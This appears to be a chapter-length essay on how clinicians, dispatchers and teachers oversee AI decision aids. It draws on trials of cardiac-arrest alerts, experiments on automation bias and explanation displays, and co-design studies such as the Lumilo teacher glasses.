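Emergency dispatchers in Copenhagen received AI alerts for cardiac arrest, in which the heart stops pumping blood. The alerts made little difference, even though they came far less often than the monitor alarms that intensive care nurses hear. The dispatcher has to recognise the arrest from a bystander's description, send an ambulance and talk the caller through chest compressions. The chance of survival falls by roughly 10% with each minute without resuscitation (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021, *On Assessing Trustworthy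 AI in Healthcare*).

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial of software that analysed emergency calls and recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. When the software identified a suspected arrest, it randomly either showed an alert on the dispatcher's main screen or kept the alert hidden. The main analysis covered 654 calls about confirmed arrests.

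Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the arrests when they saw the alert and 90.5% when they did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Recognition took 1.7 minutes on average either way. It came 20 seconds after the alert appeared, compared with 22 seconds after the alert would have appeared in calls without it. Dispatchers began instructions for chest compressions in 65% of calls with the alert and 62% without it.

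Over all the calls it processed, the software detected 85.0% of arrests, while dispatchers detected 77.5%. Its false-positive rate was only 2.6%, lower than either setting in the ward example. But fewer than one call in a hundred concerned an arrest, so more than 80% of the alerts were false. According to Zicari and colleagues, the designers had already made the software ignore background sounds, because passing buses and dragged chairs had triggered too many false alerts. As a result, the software also ignored the gasping breaths of a dying patient, which are a strong sign of cardiac arrest.

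Part of the explanation may be that there was little room for improvement. Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a gain of ten percentage points in recognition. Because dispatchers without the alert already recognised 90.5% of the arrests, even perfect recognition would have added only 9.5 points, and the trial could have missed a smaller benefit. On average, the alert also came only shortly before dispatchers recognised the arrest themselves. Dispatchers who saw it were supposed to ask again whether the patient was conscious and breathing, and if that takes 20 seconds, the average alert saves no time. An alert could still matter a great deal in some calls, since an earlier study of recorded calls found that the software sometimes recognised the arrest minutes before the dispatcher.

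Other proposed reasons concern trust. In *To explain or not to explain?*, Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022) suggest that the many false alarms put dispatchers off, and that dispatchers could not judge a particular alert. The screen did not show which words had triggered it or the software's confidence level. Highlighting those words might help, and Amann and colleagues want dispatchers to help decide what to show, since they would have to take it in during a call. Blomberg and colleagues concluded that they should have trained the dispatchers more. They had introduced the software in hour-long sessions at four staff meetings, followed by a one-month pilot.

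Dispatchers in the trial probably saw too few alerts to become numb to them, although Zicari and colleagues raise alert fatigue as a possibility. The trial displayed about 2,600 alerts over 16 months to roughly 65 dispatchers, or about 40 each, which is fewer than one a week. It seems more likely that dispatchers remembered the rare alerts as usually wrong.

The dispatchers' own involvement may have weakened the alert, which would be awkward for advocates of co-design. The project's leaders had consulted them about its design in several workshops. Zicari and colleagues wonder whether the dispatchers favoured a display that put little pressure on them to obey, and whether a sound would have conveyed more urgency. The first explanation is somewhat plausible, because clinicians in the sepsis interviews also asked for alerts that would not get in their way. But nobody compared the Copenhagen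 display with a more insistent one, and Zicari and colleagues present both explanations as hypotheses. A second trial would help, but *Use of artificial intelligence in the out-of-hospital care settings*, a 2026 scoping review, found few prospective evaluations of dispatch software and mentions only one randomised trial of cardiac-arrest recognition.

The workshops also don't seem to have addressed the alert threshold. Zicari and colleagues describe the dispatchers as helping to design the alert, while the project's leaders chose to favour sensitivity because they considered a missed arrest much worse than a false alarm. Blomberg and colleagues calculated that if dispatchers had obeyed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, about 28 for each additional arrest. That would have increased such dispatches by only 2.7%, which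 may be justified, but dispatchers would know which other patients might have to wait.

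## Do practitioners know which display will help them?

Clinicians asked for most of the changes to the ward nurse's screen, including the trend line and the reasons behind the score. But people sometimes perform worse with the display they prefer, so these requests don't show that the new screen will work better. Bailey (1993) urged interface designers to treat preference and performance as separate goals, because a project seldom has time to optimise both. He argued that only performance tests can ensure that people will do well with a system.

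The most serious objection to co-design builds on this gap. It has four premises:

1. People can like a display better and still make worse decisions with it.
2. Experienced practitioners do this too, in their own field.
3. They rarely notice the harm, so using the display does not correct their preference.
4. Co-design gives practitioners the display they prefer.

If all four are true, a team could co-design an interface that every nurse likes and that makes oversight worse.

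### Liking the weaker display

Most early experiments with AI tested laypeople on everyday tasks. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) asked online workers to judge from photographs whether a meal's fat content exceeded a given percentage. A simulated AI gave recommendations, a quarter of them wrong. Sixty-five participants saw two kinds of explanation, one in each half of the session. One showed four photographs of meals the AI classed as similar, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognised.

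Most participants (63%) preferred the ingredient lists, and 65% trusted the AI more when it gave them, but the lists left them worse at catching its errors. When the AI was wrong, participants gave the correct answer 48% of the time with the lists and 63% of the time with the photographs. When it was right, the two worked about equally well. Explanations overall raised accuracy from 68% with bare recommendations to 74%, so preference and performance did not always conflict.

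The preference also depended on what participants were doing. In a separate group of 183 workers who predicted the AI's decision instead of making their own, 62% preferred the photographs. So did eight of eleven people who thought aloud while making their own decisions. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that both set-ups made people study explanations they would otherwise have skimmed. A co-design workshop probably has the same effect, since participants may spend half an hour discussing a mock-up that they would glance at on a shift. In this study, most people who looked more closely preferred the better display, but a preference expressed in a workshop is a poor basis for a design if it reverses on the ward.

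Practitioners and regulators often ask for transparency, but it can backfire. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) had 3,800 laypeople estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Everyone saw the model's predictions, but only some saw its formula. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the model greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who saw the formula corrected this price less than those who didn't.

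This is probably because the formula took up attention that people needed for the apartment itself. When the researchers added a line of text pointing out the odd layout, the difference essentially disappeared. People also corrected the model better if they had made their own estimates before seeing it. A designer could therefore keep the explanation and add a warning about unusual inputs, much like the one in Jung's ventilator mock-up.

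These experiments show that people can prefer the display that helps them less, and that more information can make errors harder to spot. They used simple or simulated models and participants with little at stake, so they don't show whether a nurse would make the same mistake about a patient.

### Clinicians in their own field

In neonatal intensive care, monitors record a newborn's heart rate, oxygen, temperature and blood pressure, and staff see the readings as line graphs. In a 2005 experiment, which did not involve AI advice, 40 doctors and nurses studied such records, half shown as graphs and half as written summaries, and chose from 18 possible actions. Most participants said they preferred the graphs, but the group chose more of the appropriate actions when reading text, and was no slower.

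*When a Graph is Poorer Than 100 Words* (van der Meulen, Logie and colleagues, 2008) repeated the comparison with 35 staff in Edinburgh and added summaries written by a computer program. Each response was scored as the share of the appropriate actions that the participant chose minus the share of the potentially harmful ones, so a perfect response would score 1. The averages were 0.39 for text by clinicians, 0.34 for text by the program and 0.33 for graphs. The clinicians' text had a statistically significant advantage over the graphs, though only just, and the program's text did not. The researchers did not formally ask participants which format they preferred, so the evidence of a mismatch comes from the 2005 experiment alone.

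The Edinburgh study also has a design flaw. The three clinicians who wrote the summaries had also decided which actions counted as appropriate, so their wording may have favoured the changes that pointed to those actions. Their text was also longer and more coherent than the program's. The summaries' advantage may therefore have come more from expert selection and good writing than from using words instead of graphs. This evidence supports testing the plain-language line above the graphs on the ward nurse's screen, but not removing the graphs. Van der Meulen and colleagues suggested showing both formats together, but left open whether that would work better than either alone.

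*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) tested AI assistance with eight sleep medicine professionals who mark arousals, brief disruptions of sleep that show up in recordings of brain activity. The AI either helped from the start or suggested corrections after the person had finished. It gave its suggestions either alone or with confidence scores and the signals behind them. Most participants preferred help from the start, which was faster, but their counts of arousals were more accurate when the AI suggested corrections afterward.

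The participants also strongly favoured the transparent version, but whether they were right depends on which answers count as correct. Against the clinical annotations used to train the AI, transparent suggestions at the review stage gave a median improvement of about 30% over unexplained ones. When Kraft and colleagues instead used a consensus of nine annotators as the standard, AI review brought no overall gain. Among the eight people who worked both ways, the average number of true arousals marked rose from 51 to 64 out of 76, but the average number of false ones rose from 56 to about 90. They rarely deleted anything, and they added more events when the AI's suggestions came with explanations. On average, they could not reliably tell the AI's correct suggestions from its incorrect ones.

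These studies suggest that practitioners can misjudge a display in their own field, but there is less evidence than the objection implies that their preferences directly conflict with their performance. That evidence comes mainly from one neonatal experiment and the timing preferences of eight sleep specialists.

### Over-reliance

The evidence is much stronger for over-reliance, or automation bias, in which clinicians accept AI outputs they should have rejected. The definition in *Show me the evidence* (2026) also covers handing the AI a decision it should not make.

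*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Even among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The review cautions against applying these figures to practice because the researchers had simulated the AI.

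Explanations do not reliably solve this problem. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure, in which a biased AI lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points even though it gave explanations. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Accepting correct advice more often helps someone who uses the AI to complete a task, because the AI is usually right, but it does little for an overseer, whose job is to catch the AI's errors.

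*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes skin-diagnosis experiments in which experienced physicians resisted incorrect AI advice better than laypeople did. But experts can also reject good advice. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues, 2026) cites controlled studies in which people who received a second opinion from an AI ignored correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. A display that only makes clinicians more suspicious could therefore do harm.

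People who oversee an AI system rarely notice when they rely on it too much. Suppose a nurse always agrees with an early warning system that is right in 95 of 100 cases. Her five wrong decisions feel the same as the others when she makes them, and she may never learn about them, because the patient recovers anyway or deteriorates on someone else's shift. She also can't know what she would have decided without the system's score. It would be natural for her to prefer a display that helps her agree quickly, because it saves effort in all 100 cases, while one that makes her check the score adds effort in all 100 and helps in five at most.

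Two earlier studies that Kraft and colleagues cite support this account. In one, the format of an explanation changed how much radiologists relied on an AI, mostly without their noticing. In the other, clinicians said they were sceptical of AI advice but relied on it anyway. Asking nurses in a workshop whether they over-rely on the score is therefore unlikely to produce a useful answer.

Practitioners are more likely to notice the harm when they can check an output immediately. A nurse who counts a patient's breaths, for example, finds out at once if the screen is wrong. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another 2026 review, people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify. Bjelogrlic and colleagues write that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking easier than blind acceptance. This supports the clinicians who asked for vital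 signs next to the score. In that case, practitioners wanted roughly what the experimental results favor.

### Prompts to think first

Designers can also make people think before they accept the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways to do this on 199 online workers, who had to find the ingredient in a meal that was highest in carbohydrates and replace it. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some waited 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. Others saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately, or had no AI. The simulated AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions.

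| | AI with explanation | AI with explanation and prompt | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |

The prompts reduced over-reliance but did not remove it, and when the AI was wrong, people still did best without AI help. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions and overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that people did about five percentage points worse with prompts when the AI was right. Prompts are therefore worth using where missing an error does much more harm than rejecting a correct answer, which is often the case in oversight.

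Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos describe a trade-off between how well a design works and how much people like it, but their experiment does not show that people dislike the designs that help them. When asked whether they would like to use the system often, participants rated the prompted versions 3.62 out of 5 on average and the other AI versions 3.78, a difference that could be due to chance. Both ratings were well above the 3.13 for having no AI. Participants did find the prompted versions more complex, and those who liked or trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong.

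The prompts also helped some people more than others. The share of participants who chose the best replacement when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy effortful thinking and from 3% to 6% among the rest, though the smaller rise could be chance. Even a nurse who enjoys such thinking may have little energy for it at the end of a night shift.

### Treating requests as hypotheses

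The weakest premise is that co-design gives practitioners the display they prefer. Much of what they contribute is information about their work rather than a preference between displays. A nurse might say, for example, that the screen leaves out the oxygen supply or that only the physician can order a test. Practitioners know their tasks, their constraints and the consequences of an error better than anyone else does. In the sleep study, clinicians are better placed than designers to judge whether 13 more true arousals are worth about 34 more false ones. Practitioners are much less reliable on questions about their own perception, such as whether a graph or a sentence leads them to better decisions. The experiments give reason to doubt them only on such questions about perception.

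Many requests combine a real need with a prediction about which display will meet it. A nurse who asks to see why a score rose needs to know what to check first, and she predicts that a list of reasons will help. The design team can test that prediction by giving nurses old cases, some with correct scores and some with wrong ones, and comparing the decisions they make with the score and the list, with the score alone, and with no score. The team should measure how often nurses reject wrong scores separately from how often they accept correct ones, because a combined average can hide a loss in one behind a gain in the other. Causal Alignment Analysis offers another way to test requests.

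Such a test addresses two of the premises. With it, a co-design team does not have to adopt whatever practitioners prefer, and can find errors that practitioners would not notice in daily work. Showing nurses their own results might also change which display they want.

Researchers often stop before this step. Kraft and colleagues cite estimates that only about 20% of evaluations of AI explanations involve users, and about 5% test intended users on real tasks. *Bridging the Trust Gap* (2026), for example, reports that 14 clinicians preferred a combined explanation of maternal health risk in 30 of 42 responses. Like the reactions to mock-ups, this result is evidence only of preference.

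The Geneva hospital workshops that Bjelogrlic and colleagues ran also show the need for tests. Over six sessions, clinicians, patients, students and technical staff worked out what they wanted from transparent AI. Their highest priority was human review of automated decisions, which 84% considered critical. But human review protects patients only if reviewers catch errors, and the radiologists in the mammography experiment often did not. A technical briefing of up to 20 minutes, which covered the limits of explanations, barely changed what participants asked for. Bjelogrlic and colleagues recommend randomised trials to find out whether the resulting designs benefit patients.

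Another reply accepts that people may prefer the weaker display but questions whether the one that does better in a test would also do better on a ward, where staff can ignore it, as clinicians ignored the Epic sepsis module. Suppose that nurses catch 60% of wrong scores when they use one display but use it for only 40% of alerts, and catch 35% when they use another, which they use for 80% of alerts. If they catch no wrong scores when they ignore the display, they will catch 24% overall with the first and 28% with the second. This reply disputes the argument's conclusion but not its four premises.

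A hospital could make the better display compulsory, but staff may click past it, as they did with hard stops. The mild ratings in the 2021 experiment came after a session of about 15 minutes, so they are weak evidence of how staff would rate a prompt that returns every night. On the ward with 23 alerts, a 30-second wait for each would take more than eleven minutes of nursing time. A team could limit the wait to alerts with old or unusual inputs. Nurses could then identify which of those alerts probably leave time for a wait, such as one that calls for a repeat blood test, and which do not, such as one for a patient who is struggling to breathe.

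## How is a co-design project carried out?

A team that treats practitioners' requests as hypotheses has to collect the requests, turn them into designs, and test the designs before patients or pupils depend on them. A full project has six stages, though teams often skip some and return to others.

| Stage | What goes in | What practitioners do | What comes out | What commonly fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
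| Observation and interviews | Shifts, logs, past incidents | Show and recount their work | A list of problems | People describe the official procedure |
| Sorting and ranking | The list of problems | Rank needs and give reasons | Priorities | People rank ideas they would reject in use |
| Paper prototypes | The main needs | Sketch screens, act out decisions | A mock-up | A still picture hides delays and wrong alerts |
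| Replay of real data | Recorded cases, working software | Make decisions as events unfold | Adjusted settings | The recording cannot respond |
| Live pilot | A nearly finished tool | Use it at work | Records of what people did | Too few cases, novelty |
| Revision after release | Logs and complaints | Report faults, review changes | A new version | Nobody has money or time left |

Faas and colleagues covered the first three stages in short workshops about an AI grader and stopped at paper prototypes. Lumilo, a pair of smart glasses for teachers whose pupils work with AI tutors, reached live classrooms. The glasses show a symbol above each pupil's head, such as a question mark for someone who is stuck. *Co-Designing a Real-Time Classroom Orchestration Tool to Support Teacher–AI Complementarity* (Holstein, McLaren and Aleven, 2019) describes how they were designed with teachers.

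### Observation and interviews

Designers can learn how people actually work by asking them about specific events. A nurse asked how she handles a high score will probably describe the official procedure, but if asked about the last time a patient got worse overnight without an alert, she may mention a phone call that nobody answered. Holstein and colleagues used this method, called directed storytelling, when they asked ten maths teachers at five schools to retell particular recent lessons with adaptive software. Whenever a teacher mentioned a frustration, the interviewer asked how the software could have been better.

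The researchers cut the transcripts into 301 quotations and grouped these into increasingly broad themes. Teachers wanted to stay in control of the class and to offer pupils something the software could not. Many feared that technologists meant to replace them. They also complained that they already knew what was in existing reports, for example that a careful pupil was working slowly.

Tools that staff have made for themselves are another good source of information about what they need. *An Interactive Digital Dashboard for Patient Monitoring and Management* (Dachena, Gatta and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard for nurses in a Rome hospital who help plan the discharge of frail patients. The dashboard does not oversee an AI system, but its designers also had to find out what staff needed to see. The nurses had been typing patients' details into a shared spreadsheet. The designers went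 through it with them to learn what each column meant, and found that hospital records could fill 23 of the dashboard's 28 fields automatically. A spreadsheet that busy nurses maintain by hand is strong evidence of what they need, though a design that copies it may also copy its faults.

Faas and colleagues had their participants check AI-graded answers first, because the participants had practically no experience of AI grading and so could not be asked about past incidents. The twelve participants, who all had experience of grading, worked in four groups of three, two made up of computer science students and two of psychology researchers. They had 20 minutes to check a language model's marks on two exercises with 41 answers each, which left less than 15 seconds per answer.

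Most participants began by marking every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's, which they later called inefficient and frustrating. One said that the answers looked like the exams they used to mark, which brought back old habits. Participants would probably not have predicted this in an interview. But the time limit made a full check almost impossible, so the set-up caused some of the frustration.

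### Sorting and ranking needs

Holstein and colleagues asked five teachers what superpowers they would choose to help them in their work, because teachers who are asked what data they want tend to limit themselves to what they think computers can do. The teachers answered in separate sessions, first about teaching in general and then about lessons with AI tutors. They wrote each idea on an index card and ranked the cards while explaining their reasons. Each teacher then saw the cards from earlier sessions and could add them to the ranking or leave them out.

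All five teachers wanted to see pupils' thought processes and to know who was truly stuck and who needed only a nudge. Four wished they could clone themselves, and four wished for eyes in the back of their heads. "Knowing whether students really know something" ranked below most other common ideas, although tutoring software typically reports this as the estimated probability that a pupil has mastered a skill. Some teachers said a percentage gave them little to act on, whereas a pupil's reasoning would show them where to step in.

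The reasons are more useful to a designer than the ranking. Software can't display a pupil's thoughts, but it can show the pupil's last few errors, which serve much the same purpose.

Next, the researchers showed five of the teachers eleven storyboards of imagined lessons in quick succession and noted their immediate reactions, a method called speed dating. The teachers had asked for help dividing their time among pupils, but they consistently rejected a system that would nudge them to leave one pupil for another, because they felt that this was their decision. They liked a display that pointed out who might need help and left the choice to them. Holstein and colleagues mention earlier evidence that teachers' intuitions about who needs help can be limited, so the teachers may have rejected useful advice.

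### Paper prototypes

Practitioners can object to a feature when they see it in a mock-up, even if the need for it sounded sensible on a card. Four of the five teachers had wanted to know which pupils were making careless errors. In the next round, teachers saw a mock-up that showed this information as labels above pupils' heads, and all of them were uncomfortable with a computer judging a pupil's motivation.

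In this simple mock-up, the teacher looked at a picture of a class on a computer screen and put on plastic spectacle frames, and a researcher pressed a button that added labels to the picture. The teacher then said what she would do in a real lesson. She could also sketch her own ideas in blank boxes and fill in the last panels of unfinished comic strips. Whenever she asked for more information, the researcher asked how she would use it, which often led her to change the request. The first teacher found it hard to imagine wearing smart glasses, so later sessions began with a real headset that displayed invented data.

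Five more teachers then wore the headset in their own empty classrooms and moved mock displays around the room, while a researcher edited the images on a laptop. The teachers settled on a single symbol above each pupil, with details on request. They wanted good news as well as bad, partly because a lesson full of warnings would discourage them. They also wanted to keep most of the information from pupils because it might embarrass them.

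In Faas and colleagues' second session, participants listed ideas individually, discussed them in their groups and built one paper mock-up per group. All four groups added ways to sort or group the answers so that the overseer could concentrate on the important ones. Two removed the accept and reject buttons beside each answer because such buttons encourage the overseer to mark every answer. One group made finding errors a separate step from fixing them. Another added a "Board of Shame" for sharing strange or funny answers with fellow tutors.

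Paper prototypes cannot show how these choices would affect the results. Several participants wanted to concentrate on students just below the pass mark, so that an AI error would not fail anyone unfairly. This is humane, but an overseer who checks only those students will miss answers that the AI marked too generously. Sorting answers by the AI's confidence helps only if the AI tends to be less confident when it is wrong, and a team needs real outputs to find out whether it does.

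Some design choices also suit one job but not another. One group preferred to limit direct corrections because being able to change marks drew them back into grading. Exam marks don't need to be corrected within seconds, but a nurse may need to override an alarm immediately. Removing that control would take away the causal power that Sterz and colleagues consider essential.

### From four requirements to twelve considerations

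Faas and colleagues analysed recordings of the workshops and found four requirements. Participants wanted:

- a clear understanding of their role and responsibilities;
- insight into what the AI could do and how it reached its marks;
- a meaningful contribution to the result;
- contact with other people and, in some groups, with the AI as a kind of colleague.

The researchers then compared these findings with SMART, a model from organisational psychology that describes good work as stimulating, open to mastery, autonomous, relational and tolerable. They asked what the workshops implied for an interface under each characteristic, and arrived at twelve points for designers to consider.

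| Characteristic of work | Points to consider | Examples from the workshops |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | Variety of skills; meaningfulness | A separate area for borderline fails |
| Mastery | Understanding of the AI; understanding of the role; feedback | The AI's average certainty for each exercise |
| Autonomous | Choice of timing; choice of method | A place to save answers for later |
| Relational | Relationship to peers; to the people affected; to the AI | Encouraging comments to students |
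| Tolerable | Avoiding overload; avoiding conflicting roles | A request for the AI to mark again, in place of marking by hand |

These points are meant to prompt reflection, and they can conflict. A chatty AI with a human name may make the work less lonely but also make the overseer less critical. A count of unchecked answers shows overseers their progress, but may lead them to go back to checking everything.

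The theory contributed a good deal to the list. For example, participants rarely used their freedom to choose when to act, yet choosing the timing is one of the twelve points. The researchers also drew on the work-design literature when they interpreted the recordings, so the close match between the four requirements and the model does not independently confirm either. Faas and colleagues leave it to later studies to test whether the points improve satisfaction, and whether they help overseers catch errors is also an open question.

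### Replay of real data

A replay shows practitioners how the software behaves over time, including its mistakes, without involving a live patient or pupil. Holstein and colleagues developed a version called Replay Enactments. They put name tags on the empty seats of a university computer lab, and each screen replayed a real pupil's recorded work at its original speed. A teacher wearing a working version of Lumilo walked around the room for 40 minutes as if teaching, and said aloud whom she would help and what she would tell them.

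When an alert appeared, the teacher could check whether it made sense by looking at the pupil's work. If the alert came too easily, too rarely or for the wrong reason, the researchers changed its threshold or replaced the algorithm behind it. They sometimes did this during the session, so the teacher saw the effect of her request immediately. This let her help shape the algorithm without knowing how it worked.

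The definition of "struggling" changed considerably over five sessions, which used recordings from remedial, average and advanced classes. It came to combine a pupil's recent error rate with signs that the pupil was avoiding the software's hints or was still stuck after using them well. The question mark also grew brighter the longer a pupil stayed stuck. By the last two sessions, teachers seldom disagreed with the alerts. Their agreement is encouraging but does not prove that the alerts were right, since the researchers had adjusted them to match teachers' judgement.

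In the replays, teachers also revised their earlier preference for simple measures that they could understand. They still wanted such measures for alerts about misuse of the software, because they would have to justify an accusation to the pupil. But for alerts about pupils who kept trying without making progress, they were more willing to accept an algorithm that nobody could explain if it warned them sooner, because they could then check on the pupil themselves. They also found it stressful to see many pupils struggling at once, and asked for thresholds they could adjust during a lesson.

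A weakness of a replay is that nothing the teacher does can change it. Halfway through, one teacher noticed that they were expecting the symbols to react. But because the teacher cannot affect how much the recorded pupils learned, researchers can use the replay to check whether the display directs the teacher to those who learned least in the original lesson.

Holstein and colleagues did this in six more sessions. With the glasses, teachers spent more time beside the seats of pupils who had started with lower scores or who went on to learn less. The researchers had found no such pattern in an earlier study of four teachers without the glasses. But those teachers were in live classrooms, where pupils call out and misbehave, so the glasses alone may not explain the difference. The researchers treat the result as preliminary.

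A hospital could do something similar with old ward records, so that the nurses' decisions would not affect anyone's care. In a training room, nurses would watch a recorded night replayed on the new screen, say when they would call a physician, and ask for a different threshold when the alerts became too frequent.

### Live pilots

Even a display that works well in replays depends on assumptions about what people will do with it. Causal Alignment Analysis makes these assumptions explicit so that a pilot can test them. As Holstein and Aleven (2021) explain in *Designing for human–AI complementarity in K-12 education*, designers start with the result they want and work backwards. They state which change in pupils' behaviour could produce that result, which change in the teacher's behaviour could lead to the pupils' change, and how the display could encourage the teacher to make that change.

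Applied to the ward nurse's screen, the chain might look like this:

1. Patients who are getting worse receive treatment earlier.
2. For that to happen, the physician must come sooner.
3. The physician will come sooner if the nurse phones promptly and gives a convincing reason.
4. The nurse will do so if the screen shows that breathing rate and oxygen supply have risen.

A pilot can measure each step, not just the final result, so that the team knows which part to change. If nurses phone earlier but physicians arrive no sooner, a clearer screen will not help, and the team should work on the agreement about who responds. If physicians arrive sooner but treatment starts no earlier, the problem occurs after they arrive.

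The researchers ran four pilots of the Lumilo glasses with 14 teachers, 15 classes and 304 pupils, revising the design and their assumptions as they went. The glasses recorded where each teacher stood, and the researchers analysed how teachers divided their time among pupils. The final version appeared to direct teachers to the pupils who most needed them. That conclusion is based on classroom observation and a statistical model of how pupils learn with AI tutors, so it depends on the model being right. The researchers tested the effect on learning in a separate classroom experiment.

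Live lessons also brought surprises. In one class, the glasses suggested that a pupil was abusing the software's hints. The teacher thought this was out of character, went over and found that the pupil was colour-blind and could not tell the green "correct" signal from the red "incorrect" one. Another pupil typed private messages to the teacher into the box for equations, knowing the teacher could read them through the glasses. Pupils in the recorded data could not have done this, because no teacher was reading their screens from across the room.

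### Revision after release

A tool will need changes after its release, even if practitioners helped to design it. Dachena and colleagues surveyed 15 staff after the dashboard had been in daily use for three months. The staff gave it an average usability score of 61.5 out of 100 on a standard questionnaire. The researchers describe this as "OK to good", but it is modest for a tool built around the nurses' own routine. A record of which alerts staff dismissed, and why, would be more useful than an average score for deciding what to fix.

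AI systems need this stage more than most software because their behaviour can change while the screen stays the same. Suppose nurses choose a threshold that gives them 23 alerts, and developers later retrain the model on data from newer patients. The same threshold may then give 35 alerts or miss patients it used to catch. The nurses who agreed to the old workload should review the new one before the retrained model is used on the ward.

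This work needs a budget and a named person who answers reports, and projects often lack both. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) describes an academic who set up a multi-year project in the hope that funding would follow. If the funding does not come, participants lose their contact just when they have most to report.

### When errors cost lives

A wrong alert in a maths lesson wastes a minute or two, but a hospital cannot test three thresholds on patients to see which misses the fewest problems. The hospital team therefore has to settle more questions through replay and simulation. Before starting a live pilot, the team should agree on what would make it stop the pilot, and it should keep the existing alarms and checks in force throughout.

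The most dangerous failures may be too rare to appear in a pilot. For example, a fault might make the score badly wrong once in every 1,000 patient-days. A four-week pilot on a 30-bed ward covers 840 patient-days, so there is about a 43% chance that the fault will not occur. The team therefore has to stage such faults. Nurses can help by describing near misses from their own experience, which are likely to include failures that designers would not think of. Operators in control rooms and aviation rehearse rare events in simulators for the same reason.

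Staged failures tend to make people look more alert than they would be at work. A nurse who sees three faulty sensors in an hour will start looking for a fourth, but on the ward she may not see one for a year. Mixing a few faults into many ordinary cases helps, but a two-hour session cannot reproduce months of working with a system that is nearly always right.

Before switching alerts on, a team can also run the software silently. It processes live data and records when it would have raised an alert, while staff see nothing and work as usual. The Copenhagen trial similarly hid the alert in a random share of suspected cardiac arrests. Silent running shows how many alerts a ward would receive and when. Nurses can then go through the log and mark the alerts they would have wanted.

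A silent period also gives a cleaner measure of accuracy. Once staff can see the alerts, they treat the flagged patients, and some of those patients then do not deteriorate, so the alerts that prompted their treatment look false in the records. A silent period does not remove this problem entirely, because staff also treat patients whose decline they notice themselves.

The silent test has to run long enough to include a reasonable number of emergencies. If four patients deteriorate in a month and the software catches three, its measured sensitivity is 75%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The team must also decide beforehand what to do if the hidden software flags a patient who seems to be in danger. The test is no longer silent if someone watches the log and phones the ward, but if nobody watches, the hospital must be able to defend withholding a warning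 because it does not yet know whether the warnings are reliable. A silent test cannot show how nurses will respond to the alerts, so the team still needs to watch the first visible ones closely.

### Who takes part

Co-design projects usually involve few people. Lumilo's superpowers came from five teachers, and Faas and colleagues drew their requirements from twelve participants. If one nurse in ten has a particular difficulty with a screen, a random group of five has a 59% chance of including none of those nurses, and a group of twelve has a 28% chance. Volunteers may be even less representative than a random group. All the teachers in Lumilo's design sessions had already used adaptive software, so they could not speak for colleagues who avoid it.

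Delgado and colleagues examined 80 published projects that reported participatory methods in AI design and interviewed 12 researchers who had worked on such projects. In 74 of the 80, the project leaders chose who took part, and they often picked people who were easy to reach. One interviewee admitted that the team had started with people it could easily contact and left out those the system was meant to benefit.

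Some teams used stand-ins, such as policymakers speaking for the people affected by a policy, or actors hired to play patients. Others trained a model on people's preferences and let it vote for them, although the model may become outdated as those preferences change. A hospital makes a similar mistake if it invites a nursing manager who has not worked a night shift for ten years. She will be easier to schedule than a night nurse, but she may not know that the phone in the isolation room can't be heard.

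Staff time is an obstacle. Two two-hour sessions with twelve nurses take 48 staff hours, equal to four 12-hour shifts that someone else has to cover. If the hospital does not pay for this time, only nurses who can spare their free time will come. In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) argue that participation is work, and that people whose labour improves an AI system should be asked for consent, be able to decline and be compensated.

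Rank also affects what people say. A nurse may hesitate to contradict a senior physician whom she will work with again on the next shift. It can help to hold separate groups for each profession, as in Helman and colleagues' study, or to ask participants to write down ideas before any discussion, as in Faas and colleagues' workshops. The teachers who helped design Lumilo worked one at a time and exchanged ideas through cards, so no one could dominate the others. But nurses and physicians eventually have to meet to agree on who will answer an alert at night, or the designers will end up deciding that for them.

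The people whom the AI system affects often join late or not at all. Pupils gave their views on Lumilo only once the glasses were in use in their classrooms. One pupil was afraid at the start of a lesson that the teacher would spy on them, but was pleased by the end, after getting help without having to ask. Pupils would probably have raised their concerns about surveillance much earlier if someone had asked them.

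### Who decides

Practitioners can attend every session and still have little influence. Sloane and colleagues warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation invites people to take part mainly to make its plans look legitimate. They observe that when cities require workshops for planning permission, the workshops can become a performance, because the experts only have to hold them and can ignore what people say. Co-design sessions might become a performance too if a hospital required one before buying software.

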